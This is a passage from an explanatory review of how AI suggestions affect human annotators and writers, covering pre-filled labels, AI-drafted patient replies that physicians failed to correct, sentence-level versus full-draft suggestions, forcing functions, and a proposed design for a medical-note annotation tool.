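Berzak and colleagues also had students rank the alternative labels wherever the keys differed. The students had not worked on the sentences they ranked and did not know the source of each label. They preferred the human-based label 57 to 64% of the time, so the keys that gave the parsers higher scores were somewhat worse. When a reviewer had approved a label that only one parser proposed, the students preferred the human alternative 74 to 85% of the time, compared with 52 to 58% when both parsers had proposed the label. Two people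 had worked on each human-based label and only one on each parser-based label, which may account for part of the preference.

Planting errors is another way to separate the two explanations. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) describes a test in which raters review earlier marks on a translation, including false ones that the researchers added at random. The raters' agreement with the marks is evidence of quality if they keep the real marks and delete the false ones, but not if they keep both at nearly the same rate.

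A project can also set aside some documents for people to label without help. *From annotation to adaptation*, a paper on French clinical notes, used pre-annotation for its main dataset but measured agreement on 50 documents that two annotators had labelled independently from scratch, which avoided inflating the agreement figure. This doesn't test the pre-annotated labels. Testing them would require other annotators to label the same 50 documents with the AI's help, and a judge to resolve the differences between the two sets without knowing which was which.

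## Complete drafts and phrase options in writing

Letters are harder to score than labels because researchers have no answer key to compare them with. Two doctors may write good replies to the same patient with hardly a sentence in common. Edits are also hard to count, since a writer can change one comma or rewrite nearly everything. Omissions are harder to see in prose than on an annotated page. A phrase that autofill failed to label is still visible on the page, whereas a reply that leaves out an urgent warning can read like a complete and friendly letter. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, attributes this difficulty to having to recognise "what is absent rather than correcting what is present".

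Fluent, confident wording might also make people less critical. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls this a plausible concern that none of the studies it covers tested directly.

### Four faulty drafts

In 2025, Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors catch errors in drafted replies to patients. Twenty primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed AI drafts answering 18 patient messages, and edited them before "sending" them. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, four of the drafts contained serious errors:

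- One misspelled the name of a medication.
- One gave outdated advice on Covid-19 vaccination.
- One failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One offered general advice about stomach viruses when a child had signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

Of the 20 physicians, 13 to 15 missed each error and only one fixed all four, epocrates reports. Between 35 and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. Yet in the survey afterwards, 90% called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe, according to the PcMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

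These figures also show that counting only the drafts sent unedited can miss many uncorrected errors. Seven to nine physicians sent each faulty draft unedited, but 13 to 15 failed to fix the error. So for each draft, between four and eight physicians edited the reply but left the error in place, and in a hospital's logs those replies would look carefully reviewed.

No physicians answered the messages without drafts or chose from a list of replies, so the experiment can't show how many errors the drafts caused. The draft probably caused nearly all of the drug-name misspellings, since a doctor writing from scratch would rarely misspell the name the same way. Even without a draft, though, some doctors might have given outdated vaccine advice or mistaken the child's illness for a stomach bug.

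Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. This fits the argument that people see less reason to check an aid that is usually right. But the experiment did not test this explanation, because all the physicians saw the same mix of good and bad drafts.

Human review can work much better than this. *For the record* reports that review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. The difference may be that someone reviewing a transcript has a fairly clear idea of what it should contain, while a physician had to make the diagnosis herself to notice the missed ketoacidosis.

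### How often clinicians use the drafts

Clinicians in real hospitals often ignore drafts. Many live pilots use software from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, which lets clinicians start from the draft or from a blank reply. In a five-week pilot at Stanford in 2023, 162 clinicians started from the draft in an average of 20% of the replies for which they had one. They did not reply faster, but those who completed surveys before and after the pilot reported less burden.

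Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, studied a similar tool at a Dutch university hospital, where 100 clinicians sent 919 replies over 16 weeks. They started from the draft 58% of the time. The researchers suspected that some clinicians had clicked on it by accident, so they also measured how closely the final text matched the draft. Only 227 replies, a quarter, passed their cutoff of a 10% match.

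| Median | Blank reply | Draft, under 10% match | Draft, 10% match or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading before starting to reply (seconds) | 34 | 54 | 53 |
| Writing (seconds) | 88 | 100 | 74 |
| Total time (seconds) | 157 | 171 | 153 |
| Length of the reply (words) | 34 | 37 | 54 |

When clinicians kept a draft, they spent 14 seconds less writing than with a blank reply, but 19 seconds more reading beforehand. Total times did not differ significantly. Clinicians chose when to use a draft, probably when it suited the message, so these comparisons may overstate the drafts' benefits.

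The 10% cutoff is hard to interpret. It is based on BLEU-1, a word-overlap score that had a median of 1% in the low-match group. A related score, ROUGE-1, had a median of 58% for the same replies. With drafts of about 50 words and replies of about 37, simple word counts can't easily produce both figures. Some clinicians in the low-match group may therefore have kept much of the draft.

A doctor who uses only one draft in five may still miss a mistake in it. Low use would make the errors in Biro and colleagues' simulation less worrying if clinicians mostly declined the bad drafts, but neither hospital study measured errors in the replies.

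Time savings vary between hospitals. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* describes a New York University study in which AI drafts saved about 20 seconds per reply. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and finds that time savings were inconsistent, few clinicians in live pilots used the drafts, and nearly all drafts needed editing.

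### What would the clinician have written?

One way to judge a draft is to compare it with the reply a clinician writes without seeing it. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, using records from a rural American health system. They gathered 146,000 exchanges between patients and clinicians, used about 144,000 to train models, and tested drafts on three sets containing 700 messages in all. No one in the study edited the drafts, so a program estimated the edits by matching each draft with the clinician's own reply, sentence by sentence. It counted anything found only in the draft as a deletion the clinician would have to make, and anything found only in the reply as an addition.

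The best commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had instructions describing what clinicians usually cover. Its drafts contained 43% of the content of the clinicians' replies, but only 20% of the drafts' content matched anything in those replies. The combined F1 score was 0.26, which Seegmiller and colleagues interpret as a 26% reduction in editing. That assumes deleting a sentence takes as much effort as writing one, which seems unlikely.

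Seegmiller and colleagues then used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, and the score was only 0.24. They conclude that drafting tools must adapt to each clinician. But the result also shows that a good reply can score poorly because someone else wrote it. The score measures how closely a draft matches what a particular clinician would have written alone, and she might happily send something quite different.

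In a Mayo Clinic study, *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate draft replies to 51 patient messages without telling them which system had written each one. The clinicians judged that about 70% of the drafts from two systems built at the clinic needed no editing, compared with 28% of those from Epic's system. One of the clinic's systems used Gemini 2.5 Pro.

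Clinicians at one hospital saw nothing to change in most drafts from a system built on this model, while at another hospital, the model's drafts shared only about a quarter of their content with clinicians' own replies. The comparison is loose, because the specialties differed and Mayo's system could search patients' records, but a gap this large suggests that people will approve many replies they would not have written. The clinicians who rated the drafts also agreed only weakly about which were correct (a weighted kappa of 0.25), so whether a draft "needs no editing" depends partly on who reads it. Because they weren't sending the drafts, they may also have checked them less, or more, than they would in a working day.

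Seegmiller and colleagues also classified what the replies contained. This table shows small models that a hospital could run itself, before and after they were trained to cover the same topics as clinicians.

| Share of replies containing | Clinicians | Models before training | Models after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 29% |
| A question about medication | 30% | 5% | 20% |
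| A medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 28% |
| A treatment plan | 19% | 82% | 31% |

Before this training, the models nearly always gave an answer when a clinician might have asked the patient a question. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, a news release about the study, gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who took an acid reflux drug and complained of constant nausea. The AI's draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet, while a physician asked whether she could be pregnant. Nothing in the draft shows that this question is missing, and a doctor who starts by editing the diet advice may never think of it.

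The clinicians' figures may be a little high because two of the three test sets came from paid clinicians whose guidance listed these topics, including the questions. They had more reason to ask questions than a doctor answering messages at the end of the day.

The news release also says that physicians may spend more time editing replies than writing them, but the study did not measure time. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, guesses in the release that drafts will help substantially only when physicians edit less than 30% of the content.

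### Full drafts compared with sentence options

The hospital studies compare having a draft with having none. *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication* (Fu, Newman and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to comparing autofill with lists. In the study, 120 online participants acted as staff in a legislator's office and answered three letters from the public. A third had no aid. Another third could call up a menu of five sentences, either to answer a sentence they had highlighted in the letter or to continue their own text. The rest could press a button to put a complete draft into the editor. GPT-3, an early large language model, generated both the sentences and the drafts.

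| Measure | No aid | Five sentence options | Full draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes for three replies | 16.4 | 15.8 | 8.5 |
| Words per reply | 116 | 91 | 88 |
| Share of the text the participant wrote | 100% | 49% | 24% |
| Readers' rating of helpfulness (0 to 1) | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

Multiplying the second and third rows gives a rough measure of initiative. People wrote about 116 words per reply when working alone, 45 with sentence options and 21 with a full draft. They sent 31 of the 120 full drafts without any edits and completely replaced two.

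The readers, a separate group of 1,000 people, nevertheless preferred the replies based on full drafts. They rated GPT-3's unedited drafts at 0.62, so the participants' 21 words may have improved the replies. On this evidence, writing less did not make the result worse. But a pleasant reply can leave one of the sender's points unanswered, and the study would not have revealed this because it had no planted errors and no count of the points covered.

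Sentence options did not save a significant amount of time, partly because people spent almost four minutes of the total time choosing among them. People accepted a suggestion only about half the times they asked for suggestions, and some complained that the five options were too similar.

The two groups differed in more than the format of their suggestions. The full draft drew on the whole letter, while a sentence that continued the writer's text drew on only the last 30 tokens, or roughly 20 words. Participants with sentence options also chose which points to answer, while the others received a draft with those points already chosen. To isolate the effect of having a choice, an experiment would need to offer some people one full draft and others several. Some of Fu and colleagues' participants asked for several drafts.

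Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison in *Content-Driven Local Response*, with a newer model, Llama 3 8B, and 126 people answering emails on their phones. In one version, people tapped a sentence in the incoming email and saw a mix of positive, negative and neutral answers to it, two at a time. They could then ask the AI to polish the assembled text. In another version, the AI wrote the whole reply, and in a third, people typed everything themselves. Each email came with a briefing that the model did not see, with details such as a date when the user was busy, so people often had to add something themselves to write a good reply.

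The conditions ranked in the same order as in Fu and colleagues' study. People took an average of 2.0 minutes per email with full replies, 3.0 with sentence options and 3.2 with typing alone. Full replies were significantly faster than either alternative. Both aids reduced typing by about half, from 322 keystrokes to 147 with full replies and 175 with sentence options.

Keeping the incoming email on the screen may be another advantage of the sentence version. Zindulka and colleagues point out that popular phone apps show the AI's reply in a pop-up that hides the message it answers. A user then has to remember the sender's questions to notice that the reply has skipped one.

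### How many phrases to offer

Shorter suggestions leave more of the planning to the writer. In *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input*, Buschek, Zürn and Eiband (2021) varied only the number of phrases in a ranked option list. Each of their 156 participants wrote four short emails, one without suggestions and the others with one, three and six phrases of up to four words. The phrases came from GPT-2, which is much weaker than today's models.

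| Measure | None | One phrase | Three | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists from which people took a phrase | – | 10% | 15% | 19% |
| Accepted phrases that people later changed | – | 26% | 20% | 18% |
| Seconds to choose a phrase | – | 2.4 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| Seconds per email | 196 | 188 | 209 | 247 |

People who were offered more phrases were more likely to find one they could use, and they edited it less afterwards. Someone who picks the best of six phrases has less to fix than someone who accepts the only one offered, so they may edit less even if they pay just as much attention. Edit rates are therefore a poor way to compare a list with a single suggestion.

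People wrote significantly more slowly when shown six phrases than when shown one or none. A phrase's position in the list also affected how often people chose it, as it does with search results. In lists of six, people chose the top phrase 5.8% of the time and the last one 1.6%.

Buschek and colleagues conclude that offering several phrases helps people with ideas but reduces efficiency. It clearly slows people down, but the evidence that it helps with ideas is more indirect, coming mainly from higher acceptance rates and from comments, in which 22% of people mentioned inspiration. The number of phrases made no significant difference to how people rated the suggestions' influence on content and wording. Non-native English speakers gained more from longer lists, perhaps because they found more of the phrases useful, or because they found it harder to see what was wrong with them.

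The suggestions also seem to have displaced things people would otherwise have said. In one task, people wrote as a recruiter confirming an interview with a candidate after a phone call. Phrases that referred to the call, such as "we just spoke on", were 10 to 12 times as common in emails written without suggestions. With suggestions, people more often wrote "let me know if you have any questions". In birthday emails, suggestions made "hope you are doing well" more common and phrases containing "lovely" less common. These counts cover only exact four-word phrases, so some writers may have mentioned the call in other words. If they did leave it out, even a list of very short options can reduce initiative, because it gives the writer something easy to say just as she is deciding what comes next.

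### Editing and the feeling of authorship

In one case reported by Lehmann, Markert and colleagues (2022) in *Suggestion Lists vs. Continuous Generation*, heavy editing seemed to be a sign that people were less engaged with a text and had not made it their own. Eighteen people wrote birthday emails and holiday stories on their phones in three ways. They typed everything, chose from lists of three phrases of eight to twelve words, or started a text that GPT-2 continued at one word per second until they stopped it. Continuous generation resembles autofill because the words enter the document without the writer's approval.

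| Measure | Typing | List of three | Continuous text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length (characters) | 260 | 340 | 338 |
| Keystrokes | 325 | 171 | 341 |
| Backspaces | 46 | 40 | 188 |
| Feeling of being the author (median, 1 to 5) | 5 | 4 | 3 |

People pressed backspace about four times as often with continuous text as when typing, mostly to remove things they had not wanted to say, yet they felt least like the author of this text. With lists of phrases, they typed about half as much as usual and still largely felt that the text was theirs, which suggests that this feeling depends more on choosing each phrase than on typing it. Both aids made the texts longer, and people said both had influenced their wording.

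The study had only 18 participants and used a weak model, so the differences may not be the same size with current tools. A better model would write fewer sentences that need deleting, so the extra editing might disappear, but the writer would still not have chosen the words. Fu and colleagues used a better model, and their participants also reported a weaker sense of having written the emails when they were given full drafts than when they were given sentence options.

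In Buschek and colleagues' email-writing experiment, people who accepted more suggested phrases felt less like authors, although the correlation was modest (Kendall's tau of −0.28) and most still agreed that the emails were theirs. Between a third and a half of the words in those emails came from the suggestions.

People may care more about authorship when they are receiving a message than when they are sending one. When Fu and colleagues asked participants who had used full drafts, most were keen to have such a tool for their own email. They were less comfortable with their own legislators using it to reply to them.

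## Designing annotation tools around human judgement

A tool that suggests labels can delay them, show only some of them, or show different ones to different annotators. Designers can use these options to leave more of the finding and choosing to the annotator. Most of them take annotators more time, and some may make annotators less accurate where the AI is right.

### Asking for a first judgement

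A cognitive forcing function, such as a checklist or an enforced pause, interrupts a quick decision so that the person has to think about it. Another example is asking annotators to answer before they see the AI's suggestion. They then have to find and choose an answer themselves, which they can compare with the AI's.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing functions with 199 online participants. People looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and replaced it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate. A simulated AI named one ingredient to remove and ranked four replacements, with a short explanation of each. The ordinary designs showed this advice at once. In the forcing designs, people had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it.

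For a quarter of the meals, the AI failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and suggested removing a different one. These errors resemble those autofill can cause, because each wrong suggestion resulted from something the AI had missed.

| Choosing which ingredient to remove | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
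| Right, meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing functions recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost by having its advice. But overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that people did worse when the AI was right. The figures imply that accuracy on those meals fell from about 72% to 67%. If so, people gained 19 points where the AI was wrong and lost 5 where it was right, and the two balance when the AI's error rate $q$ satisfies

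$$19q = 5(1-q), \quad \text{so } q \approx 21\%$$

This estimate is rough because the difference in overall accuracy was not significant. It suggests that forcing functions are better suited to an aid that is often wrong, or to work where following a wrong suggestion does more harm than missing a right one.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly in the experiment, so a pause or a button might work as well as answering first. People rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones but did not trust them significantly less.

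People can also abandon a right answer after giving it. In Chen, Luo and Sra's *Engaging with AI* (2025), 108 people each answered 20 questions about meals for people with diabetes, first alone and then with an AI's answer. When the AI was wrong, people had been right on their own 203 times, and they gave up 94 of those right answers. Eighteen participants also got questions prompting them to reflect on the AI's suggestion, but this did not significantly improve their accuracy. Everyone answered alone first, so the experiment can't show how many more right answers they would have lost if they had seen the AI's answer from the start.

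A first judgement may also do little good if it comes too early. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people rated four products from their Amazon descriptions. They then saw customer reviews and an AI summary of reviews, in either order, and rated the product again after each source. The AI summary influenced people more when they saw it before the reviews, even though everyone had already given a rating. The reviews had about the same influence whether they came first or second.

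The study collected opinions about cameras and dog leads, with no right answers, so it can't show whether the order caused errors. But it suggests that people should see the evidence before they see the AI's version of it. In an annotation tool, that means asking for a first judgement after the annotator has read the sentence, not when she has seen only the note's title.

### Marking where to look

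One kind of partial help is the unlabelled box that Levy and colleagues proposed. In *Tell Me or Show Me*, Grundgeiger, Dering and colleagues (2025) tested something similar in a pilot study of 23 physicians at a German hospital. The physicians read some electrocardiograms (ECGs) without help, some with the relevant segments marked in colour, and some with a written diagnosis.

| Measure | No aid | Segments marked | Written diagnosis |
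|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | 56% | 66% | 80% |
| Share of viewing time on the relevant segments | 31% | 50% | 32% |
| Feeling of autonomy (1 to 5) | 3.48 | 2.89 | 3.20 |

The only significant difference in accuracy was between the written diagnosis and no aid. Marking may have helped, but each physician read just three tracings in each format, which is too few to tell.

The viewing times are more useful for judging Levy and colleagues' proposal. With marked segments, the physicians spent half of their viewing time on the rest of the tracing, compared with 69% without the aid. This did no harm in the pilot because the markings were always right, but any segment the aid missed would have been in the part of the tracing that physicians were looking at less. Many physicians also said the markings were distracting and hard to ignore.

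Boxes without labels should reduce over-acceptance of wrong labels, since annotators have no suggested label to accept. They are unlikely to help with omissions, because the AI still does the finding, which seems to have caused more of the harm in Levy and colleagues' study.

A larger experiment by the same group added markings to a written diagnosis but never showed the markings alone. According to OwnYourAI's *AI-Supported Electrocardiogram Interpretation*, 58 physicians were right 57% of the time without an aid, 75% with an immediate diagnosis, and 76% with an immediate diagnosis and markings. When they first looked at the tracing alone, they were right 70% of the time with the diagnosis and 78% with the diagnosis and markings.

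The two-stage versions also had the shortest recorded times, 57 and 65 seconds compared with 85 seconds for no aid. These times are weak evidence of a saving, because looking at a tracing twice would probably take longer than looking once, and the clock may have covered only the second look. The aid was again always right, so the experiment could not measure over-acceptance. The University of Würzburg's *Clinician-AI Protocols* describes plans for a follow-up that varies the aid's reliability.

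Highlights serve a different purpose when the answer is already on the screen. In *AI Knows Best* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), 47 trained tutors and 48 online participants judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. The AI gave a yes-or-no label, sometimes with highlights on the words that supported it and sometimes with written reasons. Highlights did not significantly change accuracy or over-acceptance, but they raised the average time per judgement from 6 or 7 seconds to between 11 and 13. Written reasons increased over-acceptance.

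On questions where the AI's label was wrong, the tutors answered 52% incorrectly without seeing the label and 66% incorrectly when they saw it without an explanation. For the other participants, the rates were 54% and 76%. Over-acceptance of the label therefore accounts for about 14 percentage points of the tutors' error rate and 22 of the others'.

### Information without a recommendation

An aid can also gather relevant facts and leave the person to work out the answer. For "Will dc", a tool could display every other line in the note that mentions chemotherapy or going home. The annotator would still have to decide what the phrase means, but she would not have to search the note.

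In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 emergency and surgical staff from six American health systems 12 simulated trauma cases and limited time to decide whether each patient needed a life-saving intervention, such as a blood transfusion. Participants had no aid for some cases, a summary of the patient's information for others, and a summary plus a recommendation for the rest. The recommendations were occasionally wrong.

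People made significantly better decisions with the summary and recommendation together than with no aid. The summary alone did not significantly improve decisions, but the two aids did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment does not show that adding the recommendation helped. Neither aid slowed people down.

The recommendation appeared at the end of each case, when many participants had already made an initial decision. It therefore worked partly as a second opinion, and some participants liked using it to check their decisions. Others thought the recommendations lacked nuance and could bias them.

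Choosing when to show the AI's recommendation involves a trade-off. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an experiment by Swaroop and colleagues in which people under time pressure answered faster, and with similar accuracy, when the recommendation came first. Annotators rarely have a patient waiting, so a delay matters less for them.

An annotator may do the same job for months, which makes learning more important. In one experiment that Mastrianni and colleagues discuss, people made decisions about nutrition. Those who got an AI's explanations without recommendations learned more than those who had no aid. Recommendations shown after people had decided produced no gain in learning.

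Information-only aids can still cause omissions, because the AI selects which facts to display. If it leaves out the line showing that the patient is staying in hospital, the annotator may read "dc" as discharge with more confidence than before. Keeping the full note beside the extracts gives her a chance to notice the omission.

### Pre-filling only reliable labels

The confidence flags in Levy and colleagues' study made no noticeable difference, but a tool could use the same confidence scores to decide which labels to withhold. In a set of 300 labels with the same error rates, withholding the 100 doubtful ones would remove 30 of the 50 wrong labels.

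On a simple count, withholding these labels would do more harm than good, because it would remove 70 right ones along with the 30 wrong ones. In that study, autofill raised accuracy on correctly pre-filled items by about 13 points, so withholding the 70 right labels might lose about nine correct annotations. The median person accepted 17% of wrong labels, so withholding the 30 wrong ones would prevent only about five errors.

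The answer changes if an accepted wrong label is worse than an ordinary mistake. Let $p$ be the share of pre-filled labels that are right, $g$ the gain in accuracy on those, $h$ the loss on the wrong ones, and $w$ how much worse an accepted wrong label is than an ordinary mistake. Pre-filling is worthwhile when

$$p \cdot g > (1-p) \cdot w \cdot h, \quad \text{or } p > \frac{wh}{g + wh}$$

With a gain of 13 points and a loss of 17, the thresholds are as follows:

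| How much worse an accepted wrong label is ($w$) | Share of labels that must be right |
|---|---|
| Equally bad | 57% |
| Twice as bad | 72% |
| Ten times as bad | 93% |
| Fifty times as bad | 98% |

The 17-point loss is correct only if people would have got every wrongly pre-filled item right without autofill, so the true thresholds are probably lower. The thresholds also come from one small study, so a team would need to measure its own gains and losses.

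Average accuracy can hide a term that the AI always gets wrong, such as "persistence" in Levy and colleagues' study. Teams should therefore check accuracy for each term, using notes that people labelled by hand, because labels that began as the model's suggestions will inflate its score.

Annotators can still miss phrases when the threshold is higher. Even the people in Levy and colleagues' study who saw only correct boxes missed phrases that had no box. Raising the threshold leaves more phrases without a box, so annotators have to find more of them themselves.

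### Separate passes

One way to keep the AI from influencing which phrases an annotator finds is to have her annotate without help, then have a second person review the changes the AI would make. This prevents the annotator from skipping a phrase because the AI left it blank, and the reviewer can still use the AI's suggestions to catch phrases the annotator missed.

The earlier example of 100 terms shows the potential benefit. The annotator got 80 right without the aid and 88 with autofill. Suppose the AI had correctly labelled 13 of the 20 terms she got wrong on her own. A perfect reviewer would correct those 13, raising the total to 93, and the annotator would keep her 80% recall on the terms the AI left blank. The reviewer would also see eight terms that the annotator got right and the AI got wrong. If he mistakenly sided with the AI on two of them, the total would be 91.

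The language-learning company Duolingo used a version of this method to build the *WhoSaidIt* dataset. One trained annotator per language labelled each text, and a senior expert then reviewed some of the cases where the annotator and a language model disagreed. The expert kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. This rule makes it harder for the AI to introduce errors, but it may let some of the annotator's omissions stand.

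The expert also checked labels at random, because reviewing only disagreements would miss cases where the person and the model made the same mistake. Duolingo did not compare this order with showing the model's labels first, so the project shows how to run separate passes but not whether they work better.

The main drawback is time, because the first person does the whole job by hand and the second adds to it. The reviewer can also accept too many of the AI's labels. Hiding which label came from the AI, as Berzak and colleagues did when their students compared labels, should reduce that risk.

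### Planted errors and feedback

A tool can include a few labels that its designers know are wrong and tell the annotator soon afterwards whether she caught them. This measures over-acceptance without a full answer key and gives her the feedback that annotation work usually lacks.

Planting errors may also give the annotator more reason to check. If 2% of the pre-filled labels are naturally wrong and the tool plants errors in another 3%, a check is two and a half times as likely to find an error. But she may begin to reject correct labels, so the tool should record false rejections as well.

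Giving annotators feedback before they start work doesn't seem to be enough to prevent errors. Participants in Levy and colleagues' study first completed a scored practice round with realistic errors, but in the real notes they still accepted wrong labels and missed phrases that had been left blank. The practice may have helped somewhat, since there was no group without it for comparison.

To test whether an annotator catches phrases the AI missed, the tool can hide a box it would normally show and record whether she marks the phrase herself. This is safer than planting a wrong label, because the tool can restore the box before saving the note. However, her recall on hidden boxes may differ from her recall on real omissions, because the hidden boxes would mostly be around ordinary terms that the AI handles well, while its real omissions are often abbreviations and compound terms.

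A few planted errors give only a rough estimate of how often one annotator accepts wrong labels. If her long-run rate is 17%, her rate on 20 planted errors could easily fall anywhere between 0 and 35%. Planting 20 errors for each of 30 annotators would give a much better estimate of the team's rate.

### Adjusting help to the person

In Levy and colleagues' study, one participant accepted 8% of the wrong pre-filled labels and another accepted 58%. Differences this large make individual settings attractive. A tool could keep pre-filling labels for annotators who rarely accept wrong ones, and give a list with nothing selected to those who often do.

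Smaller differences are harder to act on. Each participant saw about 51 wrong labels, so chance alone could give someone whose true rate is 17% a measured rate anywhere from about 7% to 27%. Two or three broad settings would make more sense than a finely tuned score. The record should also be recent, because over-acceptance changes with trust, as Srinivasan and Thomason found with doctors.

A low over-acceptance rate does not always mean good judgement. The experienced tutors in the study by Chen and colleagues followed wrong labels less often than the online participants, but they also overrode many correct ones. Across all versions, the tutors were right 71% of the time, compared with 75% for the online participants. A tool that rewarded the tutors for overriding the AI could have made them less accurate.

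A record of someone's errors is a better basis for changing her settings than a personality questionnaire. Buçinca and colleagues measured how much their participants enjoyed effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing functions raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people who enjoyed it more, and from 3% to 6% among the others, though the second increase was not statistically significant. But when answers were scored only on which ingredient to remove, both groups improved by similar amounts, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%.

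### A specification for a medical-note tool

The right combination depends partly on how the labels will be used. Suppose one hospital uses them to give the next doctor a list of a patient's conditions and treatments, and another uses them to train a model that will read future notes. Both start with the line "Pt given carbo ia for her TNBC. Will dc". The settings below are starting points for a trial, and the teams should change them once they have their own results.

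| Part of the job | Labels used directly | Labels used for training |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable terms, such as "TNBC" | Pre-filled from the start | Blank until the annotator has finished |
| Phrases the annotator marks, such as "carbo" | List opens at once, with nothing selected | Annotator types a meaning, then the list opens |
| Phrases only the AI finds | Shown to the same annotator at the end | Shown to a second person |
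| What the tool saves | Final label and its origin | First label, final label and their origins |

In the direct version, the tool fills in a term only if the model has labelled it correctly at least 98% of the time in hand-labelled notes. About 150 examples without an error would give 95% confidence that the model meets this threshold. Rare terms won't have that many examples, so they stay blank. The tool also leaves a term blank if it may be part of a longer one, because a box around "thrombus" could make "RV thrombus" look fully labelled.

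The training version pre-fills nothing. The model already handles "TNBC", so confirming that label would improve it little, and a pre-filled box there might make the annotator less likely to notice "ia".

When the annotator marks "carbo", the tool offers a short ranked list with a search box and a visible "none of these" option. The list's length can vary with the model's uncertainty. In the training version, the annotator first types what she thinks the phrase means, and the tool adds search results for her words to the list. An annotator who types "echocardiogram" is then less likely to find that label missing and settle for "ultrasonography".

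If typing slows people to the 6 seconds per phrase that Levy and colleagues measured without lists, it would add about 3 seconds per phrase, or roughly 19 minutes for someone who marks 375 phrases in three notes. The extra time is easier to justify for training data, because a model can learn a repeated error as a rule.

The tool leaves everything else blank until the annotator says she has finished reading. In the direct version, it then boxes any phrases that the model found and she did not mark, each with a list and nothing selected, so she can add "ia" if she overlooked it and the model found it. In the training version, a second person reviews these phrases and any disagreements over labels without knowing which answer came from the model. Neither version can recover a phrase that both the annotator and the model missed.

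**Logged.** For each phrase, the tool records:

- the model's answer and confidence, even if the annotator never saw them
- the options on screen, their order and whether any was already selected
- the annotator's first and final answers, and the time between them
- any searches she ran and definitions she opened
- whether she found the phrase herself or the AI pointed it out

A well-designed annotation tool records the origin of each label and keeps the suggestions that people rejected. A team needs the rejected suggestions to calculate over-acceptance and false rejection rates. The label origins are especially useful for training. A team can train one model on all the labels and another without those that the AI prompted, and see which does better on notes that people labelled without help.

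Both hospitals set aside a random 10% of notes as an unaided sample. Two people label each note independently with no AI suggestions, and a third resolves their disagreements. The training hospital never trains on these notes, so it can use them to test its model.

Other annotators then label some of the same notes, half of them with the tool and half without, and the team compares their recall on the phrases the AI left out. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 74% to 58%, the gap in Levy and colleagues' study, each group needs about 135 left-out phrases. Four notes like theirs would contain that many. But phrases labelled by the same person are not independent, so the team also needs many annotators. It should also repeat the test after a few months, when annotators have had time to get used to the boxes.

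If recall on those phrases falls, the hospital that uses the labels directly might keep pre-filling as long as total recall has risen and the missed phrases are minor, but not if they include drug reactions or new diagnoses. The hospital training a model should be stricter, because those phrases matter most for training.
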